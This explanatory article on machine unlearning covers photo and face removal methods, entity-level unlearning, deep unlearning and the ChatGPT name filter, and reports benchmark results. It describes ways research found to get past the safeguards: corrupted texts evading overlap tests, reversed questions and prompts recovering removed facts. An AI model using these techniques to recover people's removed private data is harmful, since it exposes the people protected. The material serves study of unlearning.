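Liu and colleagues also showed how to deliberately get around the overlap test. They took short texts that were too recent to be in a model's training data, made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, and fine-tuned models on them. Even when they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, a model with only 500 million parameters learned to reproduce one of the texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case usually worked too, because it changes the tokens without changing the words. Larger models generally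 needed less of the original text intact.

The claim that a model "was trained on this" can therefore mean that the data contained a particular record, some copy of it, or enough fragments to rebuild it. If a chatbot continues Alice's deleted post word for word, she can't conclude that the company kept her record, since the model may have learned the words from Dave. A company that searches its data and finds no match also can't rule out that her words played a part in training.

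The experiment also tests retraining directly. The researchers trained the new models without the deleted passages, so the models fully met the retraining standard, yet they still produced some of those passages. Liu and colleagues suggest that a unit of data could be a group of similar texts rather than a single text. That would put Alice's post and Dave's edited repost into the same forget set, whoever posted them. Somebody would still have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as one unit. The minutes, for instance, might say that "the secretary is leaving for Portugal in the spring", which gives away much of her news without repeating her words.

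### Searching for a face

If Bob captioned his photo of Alice "Summer 2019", probably only a face search will find it. The company has to compute a numerical description of Alice's face and compare it with one for every other face in the collection. It therefore processes the faces of people who made no request, and the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive.

Even a very accurate program makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose it wrongly matches one photo in a million. In a collection of a billion photos, a search for Alice would return about 1,000 photos of strangers along with the few that show her. A stricter setting would return fewer photos of strangers but miss more photos in which she is looking away.

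Even a perfect search wouldn't settle which photos belong in the forget set. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether it should contain only photos of the requester alone, or also family photos and photos with her in the background. Tests of unlearning often avoid the difficult photos. For a test with 500 public figures, *PPU-Bench* (2026) filtered out group photos, small faces and faces not looking straight at the camera. This makes sense for measuring whether a model recognises someone, but it would have excluded Bob's photo.

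### Removing a person with one supplied photo

The company may have deleted its training data by the time Alice asks. *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image* (De Min, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a developer could still remove a person's influence if she supplied one photo of herself. Its benchmark, 1-SHUI, uses small image models that recognise facial attributes or estimate age groups. The supplied photo was not in the training data, and the aim is for the model to treat all her other photos as if it had never been trained on them.

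Their method, MetaUnlearn, prepares for requests while the company still has the data:

1. A program picks people at random and pretends that they have asked for removal.
2. It uses one photo of each person to change the model.
3. It checks whether the model now does about as well on their other photos as on photos of people it has never seen.
4. It uses the result to improve a small network that determines how to change the model.

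After many rounds, the company deletes the data and keeps the network. When a real request arrives, the network needs only the supplied photo and a single training step.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, tried to make removal easier by storing something about each person outside the model's weights. They average the model's internal descriptions of a person's photos into a "prototype" and keep one prototype per person in a separate memory. The model then bases its prediction on

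$$z_{\text{final}} = z + g\,m$$

where $z$ describes the current photo, $m$ is a blend of the stored prototypes that resemble it, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the memory contributes. When Alice asks for removal, the company deletes her prototype and then briefly retrains the model on her supplied photo and other people's data.

The table gives the models' scores, out of 100, on the training photos of the people to be removed. A successful removal would lower the score to the retrained model's. Scores from the two papers aren't comparable, because the underlying models performed differently before any removal.

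| Method | Photos | People removed | Original model | Retrained model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaUnlearn | Celebrities | 50 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| MetaUnlearn | Family albums | 5 | 99.3 | 70.0 | 98.5 |
| MetaUnlearn | Family albums | 10 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 91.8 |
| Prototype memory | Celebrities | 50 | 72.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Prototype memory | Family albums | 5 | 86.2 | 50.9 | 82.0 |
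| Prototype memory | Family albums | 10 | 95.6 | 54.3 | 80.4 |

On the celebrity photos, MetaUnlearn closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the retrained model, and the prototype memory closed more than half. Both did poorly on the family albums when removing five people. De Min and colleagues think this is because the albums show the same people at very different ages. A photo of Alice at 35 gives the program little help with photos of her as a baby.

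Removal looks much more successful when it is tested with attacks that try to detect whether a photo was in the training data. With the prototype memory, the attack scored 52% after five people were removed from the family albums, and guessing would score 50%. Yet the model still did far better on those people's photos than a retrained model would have. Passing this one attack is therefore weak evidence of removal, as Fan and colleagues say. They also stress that their method does not guarantee that all information about a person is gone.

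They list other limits too. The company must keep the training data of everyone who hasn't asked for removal, and nobody has tested the method with more than 50 people at once. It was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, but that figure leaves out the time needed to build the prototypes. They regard the prototypes as sensitive in themselves, but didn't test whether an attacker could reconstruct something about a person from one. To remove Alice from the model quickly, the company has to know which photos show the same person and store a summary of everybody's photos, including those of people who will never ask for removal.

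Removing one person can also affect others who look like her. After De Min and colleagues removed 50 celebrities, scores fell by about 2.4 points for the remaining people who most resembled a removed celebrity, compared with 1.5 for those who resembled them least. If Erin looks like her sister Alice, Alice's request would probably make the model slightly worse for Erin.

### Changing what the model can answer about a person

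All these approaches aim to undo the effect of particular training records. Entity-level unlearning starts from a person, or some other entity, and tries to remove what the model can state about them regardless of where it learned it. A developer writes questions about Alice with the answers the model should no longer give, and fine-tunes the model to get them wrong. A simple version reverses the usual training step for these answers and trains normally on a sample of everything else:

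$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, g_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t) - \eta\, g_{\text{retain}}(\theta_t)$$

Adding $g_{\text{forget}}$ increases the model's error on the answers about Alice, while subtracting $g_{\text{retain}}$ reduces its error on other people and topics. Without the second term, the method is called gradient ascent. Other methods treat the unwanted answers as responses that people dislike, or change only the weights that seem most important for producing those answers.

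This has a clear advantage in the Lisbon example, because the developer doesn't have to find Dave's repost or the club's minutes. But the developer does have to know what to remove, so somebody must write down Alice's address before the developer can train the model not to give it out.

Early tests of this approach used text. TOFU trained models on facts about invented authors and then tried to remove some of those facts, while RWKU used real people whom models had already learned about. For models that also process pictures, *Single Image Unlearning* (2024) proposed fine-tuning on a single image for a few steps to stop the model from recognising what the image shows. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) pointed out that a user who uploads a photo has already seen the face, so the model can only unlearn whose face it is and the private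 information connected with it.

An unlearning method can look better than it is if it is tested only on the questions used for unlearning. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (September 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tested other ways of getting at the same information. They invented 60 people and gave each one 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents, along with facts such as an address and relationships to others in the group. They fine-tuned six models that process both text and images on about 10,000 direct questions about these people. Then they tried to remove five of the 60 with seven families of methods, and tested the results with questions the models had not seen in training.

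The table gives results for one model with eight billion parameters. "Facts" covers direct questions, such as what someone's address is. "Naming" requires the model to identify a person from an address, document or photo. "Relationships" requires it to combine clues about connected people.

| Stage or method | Facts, removed people | Naming, removed people | Relationships, removed people | Facts, everyone else |
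|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the 60 people | 8% | 14% | 29% | 8% |
| After learning about them | 99% | 70% | 71% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 92% | 69% | 73% | 99% |
| MMUnlearner, language weights only | 14% | 20% | 33% | 64% |
| R2MU | 9% | 14% | 36% | 8% |

Gradient ascent changed very little. R2MU, which disrupts the model's internal representations, removed almost everything about both the five people and the other 55. MMUnlearner, which changes only selected weights, reduced correct answers about the five people to close to the level before the model learned about them, but the model also lost more than a third of its correct answers about everyone else.

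On a smaller model with four billion parameters, the same version of MMUnlearner was more selective. It reduced correct answers about the removed people's facts from 99% to 45% and left correct answers about other people's facts at 94%. But correct answers about relationships rose from 71% to 76%.

Reversing a question often got around the removal. Sun and colleagues tested models on facts they could originally recall in both directions, from person to fact and from fact to person. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the eight-billion-parameter model gave the right fact about the person in only 4% of cases, but named the right person when given the fact in 60%. Similarly, a chatbot might fail to give Alice's address but still name her when asked who lives there.

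On their smallest model, MMUnlearner increased how often the model correctly answered that two photos or documents belonged to the same removed person. They interpret this as one privacy risk rising while another falls, but the model may simply have become more likely to answer yes. The correct answer to these questions was always yes, and the model also answered yes more often about people who had not been removed. The eight-billion-parameter model provides better evidence of a real effect, because the rate rose from 65% to 78% for removed people and fell for everyone else.

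Common facts also seemed harder to remove than rare ones. Across the MMUnlearner tests, at least one type of question recovered a removed person's medication 99% of the time, but their ID number only 31% of the time. This difference is weak evidence of what the model remembered, because 41 of the 60 people took no medication, which made "none" a good guess. Removing five people at once usually left more information behind than removing one, so a company that collects requests for several months should test the whole batch.

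The models had learned about these invented people from direct questions, whereas information about a real person is usually scattered across many kinds of records. That could make a real person's information harder to remove, though removal may be easier for a private person mentioned in only two or three records than for someone whose facts a model was trained on for thousands of steps.

### Facts that other facts imply

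Removing one answer may not be enough, as family facts show. Suppose a model can state that Alice and Erin are full sisters, that Erin's mother is Ruth, and that Alice's mother is Ruth. If a developer removes the last fact, anyone can still work it out from the other two.

*Deep unlearning* aims to remove enough facts to make such deductions impossible. Let $K$ be the facts that the model can state, $U$ the facts that the developer removes, and $f$ the fact that has to go. If a bar over a set stands for everything that follows from it under given rules, the requirement is

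$$f \notin \overline{K \setminus U}$$

The developer can meet it by also removing either the fact that the women are sisters or the name of Erin's mother. Both are also facts about Erin, who may want the model to get them right. If the model can also state that Ruth has two daughters, Alice and Erin, the developer has to remove that too. The more the model has learned about Alice's family, the more of it the developer has to remove to hide one fact about Alice.

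Unlike the statistical clues that friends and neighbours provide, the remaining facts here make the answer certain. Sun and colleagues' tests found high scores for relationships, which suggests that current methods often leave such connections usable.

Information can also return through the prompt. Bogen and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for cases in which a user supplies the forgotten knowledge and the model then behaves as if it had never forgotten it. If a chatbot can search the web, it may find Dave's repost by itself and answer from it. Fine-tuning on related text can also restore answers that unlearning only made less likely, even if the text contains none of Alice's records.

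### Removing influence or suppressing output

Bogen and colleagues trace much of the confusion about unlearning to the term's use for two different goals, removal and suppression. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the model's weights, while suppression means that the model, or the product built around it, no longer produces certain outputs. Most methods for generative AI aim for suppression, including those that fine-tune the model on questions about a person. The researchers think these methods arguably have little to do with unlearning and resemble the training that companies use to control a model's behavior.

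Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. If a filter blocks Alice's address, her posts still influence the weights. If the developer retrains without her posts, the model may still produce her address, which it learned from the minutes. In theory, it could even produce her phone number by chance, from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the data did include people's own holiday photos, some of which showed the character, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse from a simple prompt. In the same way, a model could learn Alice's face from Bob's photo or her other friends' albums, even if her objection removed every picture she had posted herself.

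A suppression method can work inside the model or outside it. ChatGPT almost certainly blocked names with an external filter, since Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. Developers could still ask about David Mayer through OpenAI's API. A company that publishes its model's weights has even less control, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the filter.

A filter also needs a record of what to block, so the company must keep the information that Alice wants it to forget. It could store only a hash, a string of characters computed from her address that doesn't reveal it directly. But the hash of "12 Mill Lane" doesn't match the hash of "12 Mill Ln", and a country has few enough addresses that someone who obtained the hash could try them all until one matched.

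### Why suppression may be what people want

The case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, is a strong argument for suppression. According to Deccan Herald, ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood had been arrested for bribery, and he took legal action against OpenAI. If the model made up the claim, there was no record of it to delete. Removing the true records about Hood might have made matters worse, because the model would have had less information about him. A filter could stop the false statement at once, which was what Hood needed.

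Most people who ask a company to forget their old address probably worry that a stranger will get it from the chatbot, not that it changed the model's weights. Suppression covers the address whether the model got it from their own posts, meeting minutes or a web search. A developer can also add suppression without retraining the model and adjust it if it blocks too much.

The law already accepts something similar for search engines. In a 2019 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain results from people searching for a name in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data or hide the results worldwide. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest equivalent for AI, but point out that it may be irrelevant when the person's complaint is that a company used her data without consent.

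### What suppression prevents other people from saying

A filter that responds to a person's name affects everyone who wants to discuss that person. Jonathan Turley, a law professor and television commentator, was on the list of names that ChatGPT wouldn't produce. Rall's *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had apparently dealt with false stories about him "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question". A student who wanted help with an essay on Turley's legal arguments couldn't get it from ChatGPT. A club secretary couldn't have it summarise minutes that mentioned the name "David Mayer" even once.

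The affected people did not necessarily want this either. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet regulation, wrote that he had no idea why ChatGPT broke off after his name. Hood's name was already causing the error about a month after he threatened to sue in 2023, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. The filter appears to have stayed in place for more than a year after the urgent problem had passed, although OpenAI could have blocked just the bribery claim during that time.

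Such a block also draws attention to the people it is supposed to protect. Users compared error messages and soon had a list of six names, which let them speculate about who had complained and why. De Min and colleagues warn that a model can reveal a removal in a similar way. If it does much worse on a person's photos than on strangers' photos, an attacker may infer that the person's photos were once in the training data and were later removed.

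The wider objection is that suppression gives companies and determined complainants power over what others can learn. In *Memory Undone*, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) argue that erasure can protect individuals but can also silence people. They distinguish between deleting stored data, removing the data's influence from a model and never collecting the data, and warn that any of these can make underrepresented perspectives disappear. If a politician gets a corruption story suppressed, that affects every voter who asks the model about it. Deleting one newspaper's article from the training data would do less damage, because the model could still learn the story from other newspapers.

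This objection is much weaker for a private address or a medical condition than for a name. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot where Alice lives, and blocking her address doesn't stop anyone from discussing her work for the club. Blocking specific information is therefore usually better than blocking a person, but it is harder to do well because the filter also has to recognise "the blue house opposite the bakery" as her address. Catching every such description would mean blocking some harmless remarks about the bakery.
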